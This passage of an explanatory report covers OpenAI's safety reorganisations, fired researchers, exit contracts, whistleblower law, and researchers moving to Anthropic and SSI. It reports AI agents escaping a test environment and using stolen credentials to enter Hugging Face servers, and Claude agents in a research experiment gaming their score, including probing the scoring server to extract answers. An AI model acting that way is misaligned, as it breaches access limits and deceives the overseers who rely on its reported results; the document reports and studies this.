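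OpenAI responded with testimony from Kolter, who said that about 200 people worked on safety there. He named teams for safety systems, preparedness, model policy and investigations, and said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. His figure of 200 isn't comparable to Kokotajlo's 16, because most of what Kolter described was the training and monitoring of models already in use, which plenty of people at OpenAI also worked on in 2023. Neither figure shows how many people were working on aligning a superintelligence in 2026, and OpenAI declined to tell TechCrunch about its current approach to aligning AGI.

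OpenAI's lawyers also challenged Musk's credibility on safety. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI, though she called this a "speculative opinion". Musk admitted that xAI carried the same safety risk that he saw in any for-profit AI company. Achiam recalled telling Musk at a 2018 staff meeting that Musk's plan to race towards AGI sounded reckless, and said Musk called him a jackass. Achiam also testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million.

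The Mendocino Voice's report on Campbell's evidence, like Piedmont Exedra's, dates Superalignment's closure to the end of 2024, half a year too late.

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, the court did not decide whether OpenAI had neglected safety or whether closing a safety team could breach its mission.

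### Safety under research

Two months after the verdict, OpenAI folded its other safety teams into research, roughly as it had done with Superalignment. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had taken over Safety Systems from Weng in 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became its interim head, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

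The arrangement meets one of the objections from 2024 by giving safety a senior executive with "safety" in her title. She is also responsible for research, so when a safety team wants more time and a research team wants to move on, both now take the dispute to her.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after a swarm of the company's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had revealed in July that the agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the servers, where they were looking for information they needed for a task.

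An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web had repeated the story and then added the denial (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

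In both accounts, senior people in different parts of the company handle different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those people still make up a team. Brockman defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", Calcalist reported. OpenAI said nearly the same about Superalignment in 2024. Specialists who work beside the developers may well spot a biological or cyber risk sooner. However, a danger that combines several fields is easier to miss, and catching it now depends on Jain or someone else whose job is to look at the whole model. OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to head Preparedness only that February, and Altman said at the time that he would sleep better as a result.

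### Three dismissals in October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. None of them had been on Superalignment. Korbak and Balesni worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. Wang helped lead the company's programme on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

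OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called it a breach of trust and insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what each researcher had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

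The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, and made it public on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, told three separate stories:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to the letter, he had tried to keep to the company's policies as they stood at the time. In a separate post on X, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job, ABC News reported.
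- Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it, and the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

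They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had hurt their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. Balesni said on social media that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Both sides could be partly right, because a person can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith. They disagree on whether the rule was clear. OpenAI called its policies clear, while Korbak and his colleagues wrote that the company was still developing them "in real time" during an unprecedented investigation. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing the policies as they stood on the day Korbak wrote to METR.

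Aschenbrenner had made a similar defence two years earlier. He too had shared a document with outside researchers, said he had removed sensitive information first, and believed he was following the company's normal practice. Safety researchers at OpenAI now have good reason to be unsure how much they may tell an outside expert. Two disputes don't establish that OpenAI uses its secrecy rules against critics, and a company with valuable secrets has to enforce such rules. Korbak and his colleagues asked the company to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its September promise to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access.

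## Exit contracts and the public warnings

The researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 disagreed with the company about what employees may tell outsiders while they still work there. Until May 2024, OpenAI also tried to control what people said after they left. It asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and warned that they could lose their shares if they refused.

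### How the contract worked

OpenAI's employees often expected to earn more from equity than from salary. Equity vests on a schedule, and people in Silicon Valley generally regard vested equity as theirs, like wages already paid. But OpenAI was a private company, so its employees couldn't sell their equity on a stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets current and former staff sell.

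People who left OpenAI had to sign a release of claims, which normally means giving up the right to sue. The exit papers also contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it, Piper (2024) reported for Vox in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised OpenAI, could lose all their vested equity.

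A contract normally requires each side to give the other something, which lawyers call consideration. In this agreement, OpenAI's consideration was letting employees keep the equity they had already earned.

According to Vox's second report, OpenAI's standard letter gave people 60 days to sign, but in two cases the papers expired after seven. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity but told him he could not take part in future tender offers. He would still have owned his units, but might never have been able to sell them. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

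Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit contract when he quit in April 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake. OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so he probably kept his, but at the time he believed he had given it up.

### What Altman knew

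Piper's report appeared on 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation. OpenAI told her afterwards that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. The spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality," when asked whether the policy had changed.

The next day Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that OpenAI had never used it, that he was embarrassed, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". On 22 May Vox published documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe.

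| Document | What OpenAI could do | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Take vested units from anyone who didn't sign a release within 60 days | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Non-disparagement and secrecy agreement | Let people keep vested equity in return for silence | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Papers of the company that held employees' equity, 10 April 2023 | Cancel equity if there was no release, cut a dismissed employee's holding to zero, and choose who could sell in tender offers | Altman |

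Altman may have signed the clauses without reading them, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare. But his statement can be true only if he missed several unusual powers over his employees' pay and nobody pointed them out to him in the following year. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it only about a month earlier. His position is weaker than Altman's because he had signed a letter that stated the condition in plain language.

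In April 2025, 12 former employees submitted a brief in Musk's lawsuit. In a declaration filed with it, Todor Markov, one of the safety researchers who had left by August 2024, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew about the exit contracts and how involved he was in them, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, but he had been an OpenAI employee when Altman gave his explanation.

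Altman also claimed that OpenAI never took anyone's equity. That may well be true, but it matters less because the threat alone could keep people quiet. Most of the former employees in Vox's reporting signed.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company was releasing "a majority" of them from their non-disparagement agreements. It kept the mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. The company removed the clause from its standard exit papers.

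OpenAI was less clear about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company didn't expect this to change. The statement addressed people who had joined competitors, but it didn't rule out excluding someone for criticising OpenAI.

### A Right to Warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share it, so the public depends on insiders. Ordinary whistleblower laws wouldn't protect those insiders, because the laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks were still legal to take. The signers asked companies to accept four principles:

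1. **No gagging:** a company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. **Anonymous reporting:** current and former employees can take concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. **Open criticism:** employees can also raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. **Protection as a last resort:** a company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

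Companies would probably find the last of these hardest to accept. The signers agreed that people should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and should first try the anonymous process if an adequate one exists. But the person with the secret would decide when that process had failed, and a company could disagree.

Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees. Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all former employees, signed by name. Two other former employees and four current ones signed anonymously. The remaining signers were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked at DeepMind and had previously been at Anthropic. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Saunders had been on Superalignment. Neither Leike nor Sutskever was among the named signers.

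Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the whistleblowers gave few details of what OpenAI had done wrong. Confidentiality agreements could explain the omission, but readers still had to rely largely on the whistleblowers' word about the danger.

OpenAI had already dropped most of its non-disparagement clauses by then. The statement it gave Goldman in August, about its safety record and the value of debate, didn't commit it to any of the other principles.

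### The complaint to the securities regulator

One or more anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Their lawyers sent its chair a seven-page letter dated 1 July 2024, and The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* made the case public on 13 July. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI's agreements

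- banned disparagement without an exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
- required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities
- made employees keep the agreements themselves secret
- made employees give up the rewards that federal law offers whistleblowers

The complaint covered contracts that people signed when joining OpenAI as well as when leaving. The lawyers asked the SEC to have AI companies tell employees that the disputed terms were void, and to fine companies even if they had already corrected the terms, according to Whistleblower Network News. They cited a 2015 case in which the SEC sanctioned the contractor KBR even though it had agreed to change its wording, so OpenAI's reforms in May would not necessarily have protected it from sanctions. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company's whistleblower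 policy protected employees' rights, Legal Dive reported.

The lawyers' complaint relied on a rule that protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. Even if it had succeeded completely, it would not have secured what the signers of the June letter wanted, which was to be able to warn the public about dangers that might not break any law.

Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) followed up with a letter to Altman on 1 August, asking for the revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He also asked how often employees had requested OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it.

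### Saunders before the Senate

Saunders, who had spent three years at OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. He said of Superalignment's work that "we had to figure it out as we went along". He thought AGI was plausible in as little as three years, and said he had resigned because he no longer trusted AI companies to make responsible decisions about it alone.

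Saunders's most specific allegation was that, for long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He didn't say that anyone had. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board had made a similar complaint about security. The two were colleagues and may have told each other about the weaknesses, but Saunders was describing his own access.

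He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put releasing products ahead of rigorous testing. He asked Congress to require outside testing before and after release, to give insiders a clear point of contact in government, and to protect them legally when they used it.

### Whistleblower law by 2026

California was the first of the three jurisdictions below to pass protections specifically for AI employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026.

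| | California, SB 53 | US federal bill | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force | Proposed | Protection for AI Act reports due from 2 August 2026 |
| **Who** | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; any employee for violations of law | Current and former employees and contractors | People covered by the EU Whistleblower Directive |
| **What they can report** | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of law | Violations of federal law, unaddressed serious dangers, or security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI | Infringements of the AI Act |
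| **To whom** | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with power to act | The EU's AI Office, among others |

SB 53 bars AI developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making these reports, and from retaliating when they do. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, tell the employee who made a report each month what they are doing about it, and inform their directors every quarter. In court, an employee must show that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report, according to FindLaw's text of the statute.

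A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The cause must also be on a short list that includes help with a biological weapon and a model escaping its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises this threshold because employees can rarely calculate the harm from a new technology in advance. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, although an employee can also sue for damages. Legislators removed contractors from the bill late on, so it does not cover many of the people who test models for AI companies.

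In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53 requires companies to justify such a dismissal if the employee made a protected report. But a concern about child safety would rarely involve one of the catastrophes the law lists, so she would probably have needed to report a violation of law to be protected.

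The federal bill would protect more people and more kinds of warning. Grassley and five other senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would cover a company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Someone who won a case could get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The protections were still a proposal in August, when Sayidali and colleagues called the whistleblower bill the strongest on offer.

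The European Commission opened an encrypted channel for reporting violations of the AI Act in November 2025. Staff aim to acknowledge a report within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Commission said people who made these reports would be protected against retaliation starting on 2 August 2026, the day it began enforcing the AI Act. Some reports about AI were already protected under rules on matters such as product safety and privacy, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

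Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would give former employees a general right to criticise a company in public, which Kokotajlo had refused to give up. Neither lists outside evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report, so as written, they would give an employee in Korbak's position more protection for telling a government official about a problem than for telling METR.

### Who could speak, and when

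Because of the contracts, silence before 23 May 2024 is very weak evidence that departing employees were satisfied. Sutskever's friendly farewell and Leike's "I resigned" both date from 14 May. When Leike criticised the company three days later, the standard terms put his equity at risk whether or not he had signed an exit contract.

Most of the detailed criticism under people's own names came after the release, including Aschenbrenner's interview in June, Kokotajlo's conversation with Goldman in August, Saunders's testimony in September and Campbell's evidence in 2026. These witnesses had more freedom to speak, but they aren't a random sample of those who left. People with strong objections are more likely to give interviews, and Kokotajlo had cared enough about his to risk a fortune.

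The contracts also help explain why Kahn's sources on the computing shortage, some of whom feared for their vested equity, wouldn't give their names. They explain less about the New Yorker's anonymous sources in 2026, because OpenAI had released people from their promises not to criticise it nearly two years earlier. Some sources may still have been bound by mutual agreements or worried about selling their shares. The release also covered only those promises, so people could still be breaking a duty of confidentiality by describing how OpenAI divided its processors. Current employees could lose their jobs, which may be why all four who signed the June letter did so anonymously.

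Later compilations don't necessarily add new witnesses. Nolan (2025) reported that The OpenAI Files, which two watchdog groups published in June 2025, draws on legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts. A claim that appears both there and in an earlier article may still come from one anonymous person.

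## Researchers who joined Anthropic, and Sutskever's new company

At the end of May 2024, about two weeks after he resigned from OpenAI, Leike announced that he had joined Anthropic, a rival that also sells a chatbot. Three weeks later, Sutskever launched his own company and planned to sell nothing until he had built a safe superintelligence.

### Who went to Anthropic

An earlier group of OpenAI researchers had founded Anthropic, and Leike was not the only one to follow them there in these years.

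| Person | Work at OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Superalignment co-leader | Joined in May 2024 to lead an alignment team |
| John Schulman | Cofounder, alignment lead | Joined in August 2024, left in February 2025 |
| Todor Markov | AGI safety | Working there by April 2025 |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Superalignment | Co-wrote a 2026 paper on automated alignment research |
| Jeff Wu | Superalignment | Co-wrote a 2026 paper on describing a model's internal activity in words |

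Schulman left Anthropic after about six months. He then became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by Murati, the former OpenAI executive who reportedly told Leike that the computing pledge had never been realistic.

Kirchner's and Wu's papers show that they were working with Anthropic by 2026, but not when they started. Collin Burns and Steven Bills had also left OpenAI by late August 2024, but that doesn't establish that they joined Anthropic too. Neither is an author of the paper Kirchner wrote with Leike.

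### How Leike's new team compares with Superalignment

Leike said his team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. Data Phoenix thought this sounded much like the Superalignment team's work. He was to report to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Anthropic's existing scalable oversight researchers were expected to move to his team.

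Leike has since said that the team studies how to align an automated alignment researcher and how to make models robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

| | Superalignment in 2023 | Leike's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Main aim** | Build and align an automated alignment researcher | Work out how to align one |
| **Scalable oversight** | Included | Included |
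| **Weak-to-strong generalization** | Included | Included |
| **Interpretability** | Included | Work for a separate team |
| **Current products** | Left to other teams | Included, through work on jailbreaks |
| **Deadline** | Mid-2027 | None in Leike's announcement |
| **Computing power** | A public promise of 20% | No share in Leike's announcement |

Jailbreaks affect products already on sale, but they are also failures of generalization, as when role-play prompts got around ChatGPT's training. The new topic is therefore closer to the old research programme than it might seem. Anthropic set no deadline and promised no share of its computing power, so outsiders have less to hold it to, although OpenAI's promise didn't get Superalignment the processors it asked for.

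The 2023 plan aimed to train AI on research that people couldn't check by themselves. The team's best-documented automation experiment since then used a problem whose solutions a program can score.

### Nine Claude models and the weak-to-strong problem

In April 2026, Leike, Kirchner and three co-authors, including Wen and Qiu, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a strong model on a weak model's labels, the problem that Burns's sub-team had studied at OpenAI. The measure of success was again performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means that the strong model closes the whole gap.

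The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. Both were small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. The agents worked mainly on predicting which of two chat replies is better, the kind of task on which OpenAI's student models had done worst.

Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which the researchers had removed the correct labels. The agent could propose an idea, write code, train models and send their predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. The agents shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code.

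Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They ran for a combined 800 hours, and computing and use of the model cost about $18,000 in total.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in only 112 hours, and these two were adjusting existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. But the low cost matters as well as the score, because at about $22 per agent-hour, a laboratory could afford many more such searches than its own staff would have time for.

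### What the agents came up with

One of their methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust the supervisor on each question. Before any training, it asks the student several times which reply is better, changing the wording and the order of the replies. It also estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on questions of a similar kind, based on signs such as the supervisor's confidence and whether it agrees with the student. Then it combines the two opinions using Bayes' rule:

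P(*y* | *w*) ∝ P(*w* | *y*) · P(*y*)

Here *y* is the reply that is really better, and *w* is the supervisor's choice. P(*y*) comes from the student's own prediction, and P(*w* | *y*) comes from the supervisor's estimated reliability.

Suppose the student gives reply A a 30% chance of being better than reply B, but the supervisor chooses A. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time on such questions, the probability for A rises to 79%. If it is right only 60% of the time, the probability rises to 39%, so B remains the better guess. The method trains the student on these probabilities, uses the trained student to improve the estimates, and repeats the process once. OpenAI's confidence loss, by contrast, gave the student's predictions the same weight on every question at any given point in training.

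A method that reached 0.93 first used contrast-consistent search, which Burns had developed before he joined OpenAI, to look for a signal inside the student that might separate better replies from worse ones. It then trained the student mostly on examples where this signal agreed with the supervisor. Finally, it adjusted the student to favour answers that were confident and stayed the same when the two replies swapped places. That last step uses no labels, so it could also reinforce a student that was consistently wrong.

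Wen and colleagues described some of the ideas as "alien", citing a method called Overlap Density, which reached 0.75. It keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation, partly by checking whether similar examples have the same label. The method is less alien than it sounds, because Lang and colleagues' 2024 theory of weak-to-strong generalization also depends on links between similar examples.

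To keep the nine agents from all thinking alike, the researchers gave each a different vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Anthropic reported that without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. This partly supports the commenter on Leike's January essay who argued that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The different directions made the agents' ideas more varied, but that doesn't mean the agents would catch one another's errors.

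In early trials, more detailed instructions made the agents perform worse. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents that chose their own sequence. The latter often ran a small experiment first to check whether an idea's main assumption held.

### Attempts to game the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

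- On mathematics questions, an agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer and ignored the supervisor.
- On programming questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also grouped solutions by the model that had written them, since some models were right more often than others.
- Agents trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation.
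- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server. They submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the higher score revealed which answer was right. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

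Anthropic wrote that its researchers had detected these entries and disqualified them. The 0.97 may still be somewhat inflated, because the agents could check their scores on the test questions as often as they liked. Even without cheating, they would tend to pick methods that happened to suit those questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that the test set had in effect become a validation set, the data that researchers use to choose between methods. Tests on new tasks are therefore better evidence.

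### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The researchers applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to mathematics and programming. They could adjust only the methods' settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human baseline for programming. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on programming. It relied heavily on the student model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

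They also tried one method in Anthropic's production training system, using Claude Sonnet 4 and data on which chat replies people found helpful. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. Anthropic called this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but according to Wen and colleagues it was the one based on Bayes' rule, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, well below the best. The production result therefore doesn't show whether the strongest method would have worked on Sonnet 4.

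Wen and colleagues thought they might have failed to elicit the knowledge in Sonnet's base model, because they had prompted it only for a one-token choice between the two replies, with no reasoning first. They may be right, but the agents' methods depend on a student model whose judgments are already useful. A method that needs careful preparation for each new model will save less human work than the $18,000 price suggests.

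In August 2026, Anthropic followed this with a study of ten alignment failures. This time, Claude trained models to do better on public tests of each one. Anthropic gave deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks as examples of what researchers can now measure with benchmarks and automated auditing tools.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses a stronger human baseline than the April experiment. Its 28 participants each had at least a year of technical experience in AI safety and a paper on the failure they worked on. But the study doesn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Its checks for unwanted damage cover only mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a method could have harmed another ability unnoticed.

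Anthropic hopes that progress on weak-to-strong training will also help with problems that no program can score. It proposes using better weak-to-strong methods to train automated researchers to judge harder questions, such as how to plan a research project. But nobody has a set of correct answers for research planning, so developers would have to assume that a method proven on scored tasks also works on planning.

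Wen and colleagues could still follow the agents' ideas, and checking them took much less time than thinking of them would have. This slightly supports Leike's claim that research is easier to evaluate than to produce. They expected the ideas to become harder to follow and check if developers trained agents only for good results, and suggested training agents to produce work that people can follow. Kirchner had worked on this kind of training at OpenAI with the prover–verifier games.

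### For and against moving to Anthropic

An alignment researcher who joins Anthropic gets access to powerful models, a large supply of computing power and colleagues who have cared about the same problem for years. The April experiment gives some idea of how much that access matters. It used small models that anyone can download, its code and data are public, and it cost far less than the smallest grant in OpenAI's fast grants programme. A university group could have done most of it by paying to use Claude. Only the trial on Sonnet 4 required access to a company's training system, and a university group would have published the 0.97 result without learning from that trial that it didn't carry over easily.

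The main argument against the move is that it strengthens another company racing to build superintelligence. Agents that can raise a PGR can also try to raise a programming or persuasion score. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause.

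The company was due to offer its shares to the public on 19 November, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that Amodei wrote a December essay setting out what he wanted AI legislation to include and describing steps Anthropic had taken unilaterally.

Anthropic would have kept competing without Leike, so his joining does harm only to the extent that he speeds it up. The benefit depends on whether the company acts on his team's results when that means delaying a profitable model. The critics' complaint about pause commitments is therefore more relevant to his decision than the general objection that Anthropic builds powerful AI. If Anthropic would slow down only when its rivals did, it could release a model even after his team found a serious problem with it.

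### Sutskever's company

On 19 June 2024, Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). Hetzner (2024) reported that Sutskever's cofounders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. The company has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

Sutskever's company, SSI, says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It plans to develop safety and capabilities together, advancing capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. SSI intends to both build and align a capable model, whereas the Superalignment team had expected to align one that others built.

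SSI also says its business model protects its research from short-term commercial pressure. The company has no chatbot using chips that its researchers need, so it avoids one cause of the shortage at OpenAI. But its investors have committed a great deal of money.

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
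| July 2026 | $5 billion, reportedly, from Nvidia | Not disclosed |

The amounts in the table come from FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, which puts the total at about $8 billion. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, cites the financial data company PitchBook for a figure of $7 billion before the Nvidia deal. Nvidia's reported $5 billion investment would bring that total to about $12 billion. The article attributes the $5 billion figure to press reports, including Bloomberg's and the Financial Times's. Neither Nvidia nor Safe Superintelligence has confirmed it.

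Gross left SSI on 29 June 2025. Sutskever became chief executive and Levy president, according to SSI's *Updates* (2025). Sutskever wrote that he was flattered by rumours of companies wanting to buy SSI, but that he and his colleagues wanted to see their work through. According to FutureSearch, Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company, and Gross joined Meta's superintelligence laboratory.

Sutskever told staff and investors at the time that they had the computing power they needed and "we know what to do". A year later, SSI said Nvidia's investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, and explained that "we reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Both statements can be true, because testing an idea on small models takes far less computing power than training a large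 model.

Nvidia invested in SSI after getting what it called "rare access" to the company's research (Nvidia, 2026). That suggests SSI had research to show, but outsiders can't rely much on Nvidia's judgment because it also sells the chips on which SSI will spend much of its money.

### What Sutskever has said about his method

SSI had published no model, product or paper by October 2026, according to FutureSearch. The best public account of Sutskever's thinking is his November 2025 interview with Patel, in which he described what he wanted to build but not how he would train it.

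When asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said "maybe". He said staying out of the market let the company avoid a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs. But he also said the technology might take a long time, and he had come to think people need to see powerful AI because they can't easily imagine it from an essay. Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer largely because people used them and corrected the failures. Sutskever replied that even going straight to superintelligence would include a gradual release.

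Sutskever imagined superintelligence as a system that could learn any job, rather than a finished one that already knew them all. He compared it to a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. Copies of it could learn different jobs at the same time. Patel suggested that if the copies then pooled what they had learned, the result could amount to a superintelligence even if the AI never redesigned itself.

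On alignment, Sutskever returned to the problem that Burns's sub-team had studied. He suggested that AI systems are fragile in how they learn and pursue human values, and that both weaknesses might be examples of unreliable generalization. He said some of the alignment problem might become easier if researchers understood why people generalize so much better than machines. He called the questions that follow from this "still unanswerable" and said nobody yet knew how to build the kind of AI he had in mind. He had sounded more confident in his message to investors four months earlier.

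Sutskever proposed that such an AI should care about sentient life in general, not only human life. He thought this might be easier because the AI would itself be sentient, and people seem to feel empathy by using the same parts of the brain to understand others and themselves. The argument holds only if the AI is sentient and develops a similar mechanism.

Patel objected that most sentient beings could eventually be AIs, so a system that cared about all of them equally might give humans little weight. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best one. He also said people might not like what an extremely powerful system did if it pursued even a sensible aim single-mindedly. He thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help, but didn't know how to do it. An AI that cares about sentient life could also have good reasons to refuse what people ask of it, unlike the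 systems Superalignment had wanted to build.

In August 2026, SSI was rumoured to be about to release a model. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, expected a launch within days. Unnamed experts told the paper that the model could update its own weights while reading a document, whereas existing models keep new information only temporarily. SSI confirmed none of this, and no launch followed. FutureSearch then cut its estimated probability of SSI releasing or announcing anything in 2026 from 38% to 8%.

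The rumour does fit Sutskever's description of an AI that learns on the job. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, warned in Globes that constant learning could change a model's nature in unexpected ways. Constant learning would also make a model harder to test, because its weights would keep changing after the test and the results may no longer apply.

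## Researchers who turned to forecasting

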